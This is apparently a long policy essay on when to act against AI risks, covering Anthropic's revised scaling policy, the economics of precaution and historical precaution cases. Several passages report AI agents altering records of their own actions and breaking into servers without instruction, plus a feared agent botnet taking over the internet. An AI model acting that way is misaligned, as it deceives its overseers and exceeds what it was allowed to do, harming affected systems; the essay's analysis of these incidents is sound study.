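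CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, reports that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible. The company instead gave access to selected partners, including Amazon's cloud business, through Project Glasswing. This was meant to give defenders a head start before less careful developers had similar models.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a capability under active assessment but set no threshold for them. A new version removed that reference on 24 February, six weeks before the company held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI in the weeks before the Mythos announcement, suggested that Anthropic may have come to see cyberattacks as unlikely to be catastrophic.

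Anthropic restricted the model's release even though its written policy did not require it to. Companies can evidently take such precautions, which are useful when a danger falls outside the categories a policy lists. But if Anthropic had decided not to restrict release, outsiders would have had no commitment to hold it to. The restriction also applied only to release. According to the online notes *Claude Mythos Preview*, an early version had been running inside the company since 24 February.

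### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February. Anthropic had described earlier versions as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

| | Before | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards could not keep risk acceptable | Promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
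| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | One threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, another for dramatic acceleration | One threshold, for dramatic acceleration |
| Cyberattacks | Under active assessment | No mention |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, plus a list of safety goals |

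Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. One is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which people who worry about racing fear most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

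The promise in the original policy also had an exception, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. As Williams and Freund point out, the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle, though Anthropic did not correct people who thought they were unconditional.

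Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, test results were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that risk was low or show that it was high, and the wet-lab trial it supported took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND considers its own top security standard "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it will probably require help from the national security community.

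Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company and, in his view, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but his account points to a serious problem with any trigger that a company applies to itself, because harsher consequences give the company a stronger incentive not to find that the condition has been met.

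### Do thresholds move when they bind?

The critic who replied to Karnofsky calls the change a broken promise. Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had dismissed the critic's warnings that the company could not secure its model weights against state-backed hackers in time.

The history of Anthropic's policy partly supports the charge that companies weaken commitments that become inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. That version also dropped a safety margin meant to allow for a sixfold scale-up of the model, because the company could not reliably predict what scaling would do. Both changes made the policy easier to comply with, though each has a sensible explanation. Rushed tests can be worse, and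 a margin that nobody can measure offers little protection.

The threshold for automated AI research is a more troubling example. Two weeks before version 3 appeared, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but warned that this was becoming harder to conclude with confidence. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to present a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3 removed both the threshold and the requirement, though Anthropic now publishes reports that cover some of the same material.

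Anthropic has since revised the remaining research threshold twice. It would now consider the threshold crossed if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress in AI capabilities had doubled, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. A July 2026 revision clarifies that a large contribution from AI does not meet the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier pace, which is right at the threshold. But METR used a different baseline, so the estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

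Other revisions made the policy stricter. The October 2024 version introduced the threshold for AI research and the burden of proof that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so it was not a last-minute attempt to avoid the policy's requirements. He was nonetheless responding to a problem he foresaw. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

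### Would a pause by one company achieve anything?

Karnofsky defends the change mainly by arguing that a unilateral pause would probably have achieved little. Some companies close behind Anthropic would have used it to win customers, investors and staff. He expected the public to see a pause as a false alarm, since the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Anthropic would also have lost influence, because a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is in the lead.

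Williams and Freund accept much of this but see a cost that Karnofsky plays down. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have prompted governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the decision to go ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the precedent. Williams and Freund still prefer an honest revision to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they had already doubted that it would pause.

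Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to pause automatically, especially on ambiguous evidence, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about trust. Governments and competitors cannot rely on a commitment that a company will revise whenever it thinks keeping it would be a mistake. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. Publishing that document would at least let outsiders judge later whether those circumstances had arisen.

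### Have the conditions for a pause already been met?

Some people who favour a pause apply the same complaint to the whole industry. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would honour the conditions for a pause that they might have written several years ago. Someone writing in 2020, for instance, might have named AI that appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developers' aims. They argue that models have now met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They count near misses because they think a precaution is due when a system looks potentially dangerous.

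People get used to each new capability when no disaster follows, so a condition that would have alarmed them in 2020 may seem ordinary by the time a model meets it. The OpenAI agents that altered records of their own actions in July would probably have met the condition about deception.

But nobody made these commitments, and someone writing them now can choose conditions they know models have already met. A condition written in 2020 would also have been a guess about which abilities would turn out to be dangerous, and some guesses would have been wrong. This difficulty arose with Anthropic's 2023 policy, which treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for ASL-3. In October 2024 the company made that ability a checkpoint for more testing instead, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify such strong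 safeguards. The change may have reflected learning or rationalisation, but a retroactive commitment would enforce the original condition in either case.

The proposed pause is also a much stronger remedy than the argument justifies. Safety researchers may never agree on which safeguards are enough, so a pause that waits for their agreement might never end. The argument better supports requiring an explanation. When a model meets a condition that people once considered alarming, the company should have to say what anyone has learned since then that makes the condition less alarming.

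### What a legal trigger would change

In 2025, companies that reached their voluntary thresholds applied the required safeguards, which were affordable and let them keep selling their models. Anthropic's policy also had higher thresholds, where compliance could have meant a long pause, but the company rewrote the policy before they were tested.

A law could remove one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so, because it would also bind the company's domestic competitors, and a company's board could not repeal it. But the tests would be just as ambiguous, and a law would not make an impossible security standard achievable. Companies might be even more reluctant to report that a model had crossed a threshold if the report led to a government order. The three cases provide no evidence of how such a law would work, because no regulator could enforce the thresholds and competitors did not share them.

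California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer sets the thresholds in its own framework.

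## What it costs to act too early or too late

A law that holds back a model costs money whether or not the model is dangerous. Having no such law costs nothing until a dangerous model appears, and may then cost far more. A break-even rule puts both mistakes on one scale. Let *p* be the chance of the harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss that people can avert only by acting now, and *c* the cost of acting. Acting now pays if:

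**p × L × e > c**

Suppose a measure costs $50 billion and guards against a $5 trillion loss, 40% of which is avoidable only by acting now. Acting now breaks even when the chance of the loss is 50 / (5,000 × 0.4), or 2.5%.

If each danger has a 1 in 40 chance of being real, about 39 of every 40 precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. A government that took 40 precautions at $50 billion each would spend $2 trillion and avert a $2 trillion loss in the one case where the danger was real. So a false alarm is poor evidence that the decision was bad, and a government that never has one is probably acting too late on the gravest dangers.

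The least certain inputs are usually *p* and *e*. Estimates of *p* can span a very wide range even for machines that engineers understand in detail. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors that put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that range runs from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years. The estimate also left out human error.

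People argue much more about *p* than about *e*, although both have the same weight in the rule. If the same measure would work just as well next year, *e* is zero and there is no reason to adopt it today, however grave the danger. If a rival developer would probably cause the harm anyway, *e* is small. If *e* is 4% instead of 40%, the break-even chance in the example rises from 2.5% to 25%. The share *e* is high just before an irrevocable step, such as publishing a model's weights.

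The rule also treats a 2.5% chance of losing $5 trillion as no worse than losing $125 billion for certain. Anyone who gives catastrophes extra weight would act at a lower probability.

### What a delay can teach

A government can often wait and learn more before deciding, and being able to wait matters most when one of its choices is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point about land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made it independently the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing it is irreversible, but a government that leaves it standing can clear it later, after finding out whether it contains anything valuable.

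Conventional cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for ever. Arrow and Fisher's approach compares clearing it now with waiting and then choosing, which makes clearing harder to justify. Economists call the gain from waiting "quasi-option value", and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to a company with a new model. Suppose releasing it earns the company 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it at any time causes a loss of 200.

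| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − (10% × 200) | 0 |
| Hold for one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 90% × 10 | 9 |
| Hold for one period, learn nothing | Releasing would give 10 − 20 = −10, so never release | 0 |

Holding the model back is worth 9 if the company learns in the meantime whether the model is dangerous, and nothing if it does not. In practice, the company would have only imperfect evidence. One of the hypothetical tests discussed earlier catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Waiting for that test and releasing the model if it passes is worth 4.3. With the test that catches only 40% of dangerous models, releasing the model after a pass would lose 3.3 on average, so the company would never release it and the delay would be worth nothing.

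Delay can also lose more value than the information adds. In this example, if the chance of danger were 2%, releasing now would be worth 16, and waiting for perfect information would be worth only 9.8. Waiting is better than releasing immediately only when the chance of danger is above about 5.3%.

A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic has asked Congress to consider, is worth little unless researchers can use the time for work that could change the decision. There is little evidence on how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

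People who expect to learn more about a risk can wait until they do, which avoids wasted effort, or act before then, which keeps the danger smaller in the meantime. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when the prospect of learning favours acting early. They modelled a product that may prove toxic and whose harm grows with total past use, as with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

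They found that expecting to learn more has two opposing effects. A society that knows more will manage the product better, so it can expect to be better off later and has less reason to hold back today. But it will also react more strongly to whatever it learns, which makes its future more variable and gives prudent people a reason to hold back. Where the theory gives a clear answer, the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence, which measures how readily they save against uncertainty, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

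Under the common assumption of constant relative risk aversion γ, prudence at consumption *x* is (γ + 1)/*x* and risk aversion is γ/*x*. The condition then reduces to γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the prospect of better science does not by itself justify acting early.

Irreversible harm adds a separate reason for caution. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, better information cut the best level of early use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when nobody could reduce the accumulated stock. If γ is above 1, the two reasons can have opposite effects on the best level of early use. For AI, the closest equivalent to this stock is the number of copies of a model with published weights. A model that runs only on its developer's servers leaves much less behind when the developer switches it off.

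### Rules that are hard to repeal

A precaution can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed that people who invest in pollution control cannot quickly get their money back if they learn that the damage is low. In a model where controls could never be loosened, he found that early precaution was no longer the best policy.

A law that nobody can repeal has the same effect. Suppose a rule costs 10 in each period it is in force and prevents all harm. There is a 10% chance of a danger that, without the rule, would cause a loss of 200 over two periods. Everyone learns whether the danger is real at the end of the first period. Let *s* be the share of the loss that would come in the first period.

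| Policy | Expected cost of the rule | Expected harm avoided | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Temporary rule now, renewed only if the danger is real | 10 + (10% × 10) = 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Wait, then regulate only if the danger is real | 10% × 10 = 1 | 20 × (1 − *s*) | 19 − 20*s* |

The permanent rule is better than waiting only if more than 95% of the loss would come in the first period. For the temporary rule, the threshold is 50%. An expiry date therefore makes early action much easier to justify, provided that legislators let the rule expire. They may not, since companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep a rule that newcomers cannot afford. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to stall until the rule lapses.

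### How quickly an economy should adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the logic of waiting to a whole economy. In its model, each sector uses an old technology or switches to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but people become slightly more confident each year that it is not, as long as none has happened.

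A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds μ × λ × η × *K*, where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, and *K* is the total future loss from being stuck. As the years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the sectors with the smallest potential damage switch first.

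Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of leading to disaster, after 20 years on average. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and a sector using the technology would have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old one. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption of the new technology. It takes almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

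If damage is assumed to be proportional to a technology's capability, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, because its damage would also grow faster. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the benefit, the result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption.

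Companies bear only part of the damage AI causes, so without regulation they adopt it too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting it would require very detailed information. Governments could instead let sectors with low potential damage adopt AI freely and make the others wait until a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation, though regulators would need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

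The timescales depend heavily on the assumptions. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one and after ten years is only 6% better in the slower case, or 20% better in the faster one, so delay forgoes little benefit at first. Delaying an AI system that is already much better at its task than whatever it replaces would forgo more.

Learning is also very slow in this model because the only evidence is that no disaster has happened yet. One year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming from 20% to 19.2%, and twenty years lower it to about 8.4%. The model therefore supports a gradual rollout over decades much better than a pause of a few months spent only waiting. Researchers could learn far more by running informative experiments during a pause, but the model does not include such experiments.

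Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or add to the risk, and that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation prevents misuse. Their model has no rival countries, and it covers the spread of a technology through the economy, so it is little help in understanding an accident inside the company that builds it, like the one in July. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions, which is sensible given how little anyone knows about the model's inputs.

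### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In terms of the break-even rule, waiting improves the estimates of *p* and *L*, but it also shrinks *e* and raises *c*.

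Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove by the time it became clear that they harm learning. The dilemma is milder but still exists for a model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within days of its launch, but a year later many more businesses might have built their work around it.

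Collingridge recommended that governments favor options whose mistakes show up early and are easy to correct, rather than ban whatever they do not understand. This approach suits harms that start small, but it helps less if the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) accepted that regulation means balancing the cost of being too restrictive against the hazards of being too permissive, but all its case studies were of governments that had acted too late. No suitable examples of the opposite mistake emerged when the editors invited industry representatives to submit them, although critics of precaution often claim that regulators have a long history of overreacting.

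For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms themselves. They collected 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation, mostly from a few critical books and articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and scientists had since reached at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there.

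Only four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs.

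About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that had led to no regulation, cases where the critics had considered only one of several risks, and cases where a precaution would have created another danger.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count can't establish this. Their 88 cases are a list of critics' complaints rather than a sample of precautions, so the four false alarms among them don't show how often precautions fail. About 29 of the 88 were real risks, so roughly one in eight of the cases with a settled answer was a false alarm. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out important costs. For example, it excludes the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine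 causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, although vaccination rates in Britain fell.

Hansen and Tickner also compare their four cases with the much larger number of warnings that governments ignored. That comparison is just as unreliable, because the European Environment Agency looked for cases of late action when it compiled *Late lessons from early warnings*. The report says that most of the cases in both volumes are of this kind, though PreventionWeb notes that five stories in the second volume show the benefits of responding quickly.

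If false alarms are in fact rare, that may be because regulators acted too late, waiting for much stronger evidence than the break-even rule requires.

### The swine flu vaccine that nobody needed

The 1976 vaccination programme shows how a false alarm can look reasonable at the time. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Experts believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine before it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and some people died as a result of the programme.

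Earlier pandemics had cost the United States about $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If the vaccine could have averted half of such a loss, the programme would have broken even with a 4% to 7% chance of a pandemic. This estimate is rough because it ignores inflation and the vaccine's side effects, but officials at the time had good reason to think the chance was higher.

They may have missed a better option. A member of the expert committee suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept most of the protection while postponing the irreversible step of injecting 200 million people. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. He had some evidence, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the major outbreaks. The stockpile would have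 worked only if the warning came early enough to leave time for a response, which is the same problem that determines a trigger's safety margin.

A smaller remedy succeeded in another of the 88 cases. In the late 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form carcinogens in the body. They instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add a substance that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no confirmable levels of the carcinogens.

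### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations and used fossil fuels instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) finds that this made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates that these extra deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. This is evidence for Sunstein's objection that precautions carry risks of their own. The deaths from cold were also far harder to notice than deaths from a reactor accident.

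But the comparison with the accident does not show that the shutdown was a mistake. The shutdown was meant to prevent another accident, so the extra deaths should be compared with the deaths another accident would have caused, multiplied by its chance of happening. That number might well be even smaller than the first accident's death toll, but Neidell and colleagues would have to estimate it to settle the question. A later version of the study, under a different title, makes a weaker claim in its abstract.

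The shutdown's side effects are easier to measure than those of most precautions because it was sudden, affected a whole country, and raised the cost of heating, which people need to survive. If delaying an AI model held up a medical discovery, the harm could be large, but a study like this one might never detect it because nobody could identify the patients who would have lived.

### Two precautions that could be adjusted

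In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. No accident had happened, but they feared, for instance, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experiments suggested the danger was much smaller than feared.

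The moratorium may well have been a false alarm. James Watson, who had signed the original request, later regarded the whole effort as an overreaction. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered specific experiments, and the rules that replaced it became looser as scientists learned more. It therefore had most of the features that limit the harm a precaution does if it comes too early.

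It is also a favourite example because it went smoothly, and people are less likely to remember moratoriums that collapsed or never ended. The field was small and depended heavily on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the guidelines, but a frontier AI company has billions of dollars at stake in its next model. The absence of a disaster is also ambiguous, because the danger may never have existed or the safety rules may have prevented it.

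The Montreal Protocol dealt with a danger that turned out to be real. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to the protocol in September 1987, before researchers had published the measurements that firmly tied the hole to CFCs.

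The original Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, and within five years governments had tightened the target to a complete phase-out. Knowing that they could tighten the limit later made it easier for governments to agree on a weaker one while the evidence was incomplete. This differs from the usual argument for adjustable rules, which is that they can be loosened.

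The Montreal Protocol could count as early because it preceded conclusive proof, or as late because it came thirteen years after the first warning. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and a 2022 United Nations assessment expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) lists ozone damage among cases marked by scientific uncertainty, surprises or ignored evidence.

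The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful environmental treaty ever, so it is a poor guide to how such efforts usually turn out. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were within reach, so *c* was low. With AI, no substitute offers the benefits of a more capable model without the capability.

### What late action has cost

Bommasani and colleagues draw most of their lessons from governments that acted late. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the first American regulation, in 1966, required only a mild warning on cigarette packets. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to a settlement that cost them at least $200 billion over 25 years. Energy companies had sophisticated research on global warming by the late 1960s. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted it with considerable accuracy, while the company publicly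 called such projections uncertain.

In both industries, knowledge grew while governments waited, but much of it stayed inside the companies. This undermines the usual case for delay, because waiting is useful only if decision-makers find out what others have learned. It also makes both cases imperfect examples of regulation under uncertainty, since a duty to disclose might have changed the outcome even if governments had taken no precautions against an unproven harm.

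Seat belts are a better example of delay in the face of good evidence. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. By government estimates, they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. The requirement was cheap and did not make cars less useful, so it would have done little harm even if the danger had been overstated. Few proposed limits on frontier AI are as easy to justify, though a requirement to report incidents comes close.

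Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a reasonable way to find lessons, but it excludes cases where early rules would have achieved nothing, and none of their main cases is a false alarm. They also warn that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Governments could enforce seat belt laws and building codes within their own borders, but software crosses borders easily.

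Their case about internet security is the closest to AI and the hardest to judge. The early internet connected a small community of users who trusted one another, and its designers gave little thought to attacks from inside. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant only to count the machines on the network, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and by 2002 commercial networks had grown up around them.

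The damage from this delay is hard to quantify, even in hindsight. Bommasani and colleagues put the yearly damage to the United States in the millions of dollars, but also give consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. The effects of acting earlier are no clearer. Bommasani and colleagues credit the same early design decisions with making a global network possible, so stricter security in 1976 might have produced a safer internet or a much smaller one.

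## The positions on how early to act

Few people in the AI debate want to restrict models without any evidence or wait for a catastrophe before acting. People disagree about what to do between these extremes, and six positions have attracted serious support. Some people hold more than one. For example, Rishi Bommasani, the first-named author of California's report, has argued both for tying regulation to evidence and for putting society's resilience first.

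### Regulate on demonstrated evidence

Around the time of the 2024 fight over SB 1047, Bommasani and other academics called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes their idea of a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to policy responses. A condition might be a demonstrated harm or a specific model capability. Until a condition arises, companies face few burdens and legislators don't spend time or risk their credibility on dangers that may never appear. Once one does, the government already has a response planned, and companies will find it hard to dismiss the rule as speculation.

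But nobody wants to see the worst dangers demonstrated. Even Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, said that protecting the public could not wait for a major catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper and two co-authors, argues that a very high standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes that the first rules require people to look for evidence.

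Bommasani can accept most of this objection. The blueprint counts capabilities as evidence, so it does not require a disaster before acting, and neither does the later California report. The objection is stronger against people who use the phrase "evidence-based" without naming any finding that would change their minds. Transformer suggests that some of them may just want no regulation.

The evidence has changed for those who do name conditions for acting. In 2024, Transformer wrote that no AI system had carried out a catastrophic cyberattack. None of the incidents described so far was catastrophic, but since then agents have broken into a company's servers and a government's health portal without anyone telling them to. By this position's standard, those events justify rules on containing agents and reporting what they do, but they are much weaker support for slowing AI development in general.

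### Prepare now and restrict when a trigger fires

Karnofsky's if-then commitments also take effect only once a condition is met, but companies and governments prepare for it beforehand. Transformer gives a practical reason to start early, which is that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would double six times in that period, for example from one hour to 64 hours, or eight working days.

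Transformer wanted a law that required companies to write commitments and keep them, but thought it was too soon for the law to specify the commitments, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for or which safeguards would work.

Critics who want governments to slow AI directly think that testing followed by safeguards has taken years of effort and achieved little. They say nobody has worked out how a test result would trigger a government decision, and that the researchers who designed tests and company policies could instead have pushed for legal liability or limits on data centres, or explained the danger to legislators. Defenders reply that campaigns for an immediate pause achieved even less, and that a global pause in 2023 would have prevented much useful safety research while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. They argue that their approach has at least changed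 how companies behave and influenced SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Both sides have a point. So far, the triggers that companies set for themselves have led to manageable safeguards but no pause. Supporters of triggers should lose confidence in them if the tests turn out to have missed a dangerous capability, or if a trigger is met and nobody applies the burdensome measure attached to it. Karnofsky himself has already given up on the older kind of specific commitment by a single company.

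### Put resilience and reform first

A third group expects AI to keep improving quickly but thinks that people pay too much attention to slowing it down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit called STABL that will work from this view. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether that person takes seriously the bottlenecks, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, that stand between a capable model and its effects.

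Many AI executives answer yes to the first question and neglect the second. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Others see the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both questions and want to reform the institutions.

Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Many sceptics stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask how to make drug testing faster. They reason about danger in a similar way. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a society that can withstand misuse, rather than one that depends on making every model behave well or keeping models from people who would misuse them. They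 call this resilience the most neglected defence.

The view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean minor. They rejected the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species.

However, bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may also slow the defences. A hospital that needs five years to adopt a diagnostic tool will probably be slow to replace its vulnerable software. Attackers don't need anyone's approval, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not have to wait for an institution to adopt them.

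But restrictions on a model no longer protect people if a thief steals it, its developer publishes its weights, or a foreign company builds its own, and then only the defences of the people under attack still help. Kapoor and colleagues also grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as they think it has in the resistance to self-driving cars.

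Kapoor and colleagues have been unusually clear about which evidence they are watching. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with answers that a computer can check. The group sees a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones, so its CRUX project tests agents on long, messy work, including research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The group will repeat the exercise with newer models, and if reviewers begin to accept the papers, it will lose one of its main reasons for doubting an explosion in AI progress.

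METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI can greatly speed up research even while people make the important choices, so a run of rejections would be less informative than it sounds.

### Slow down now

The call for a slowdown that dominated September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that companies were building minds at or above the human level without understanding what those minds want. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, without halting training.

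His first reason was that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm of agents with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's assessment supports the claim about acceleration, at least for Anthropic, but the date for the botnet is Amodei's own judgement.

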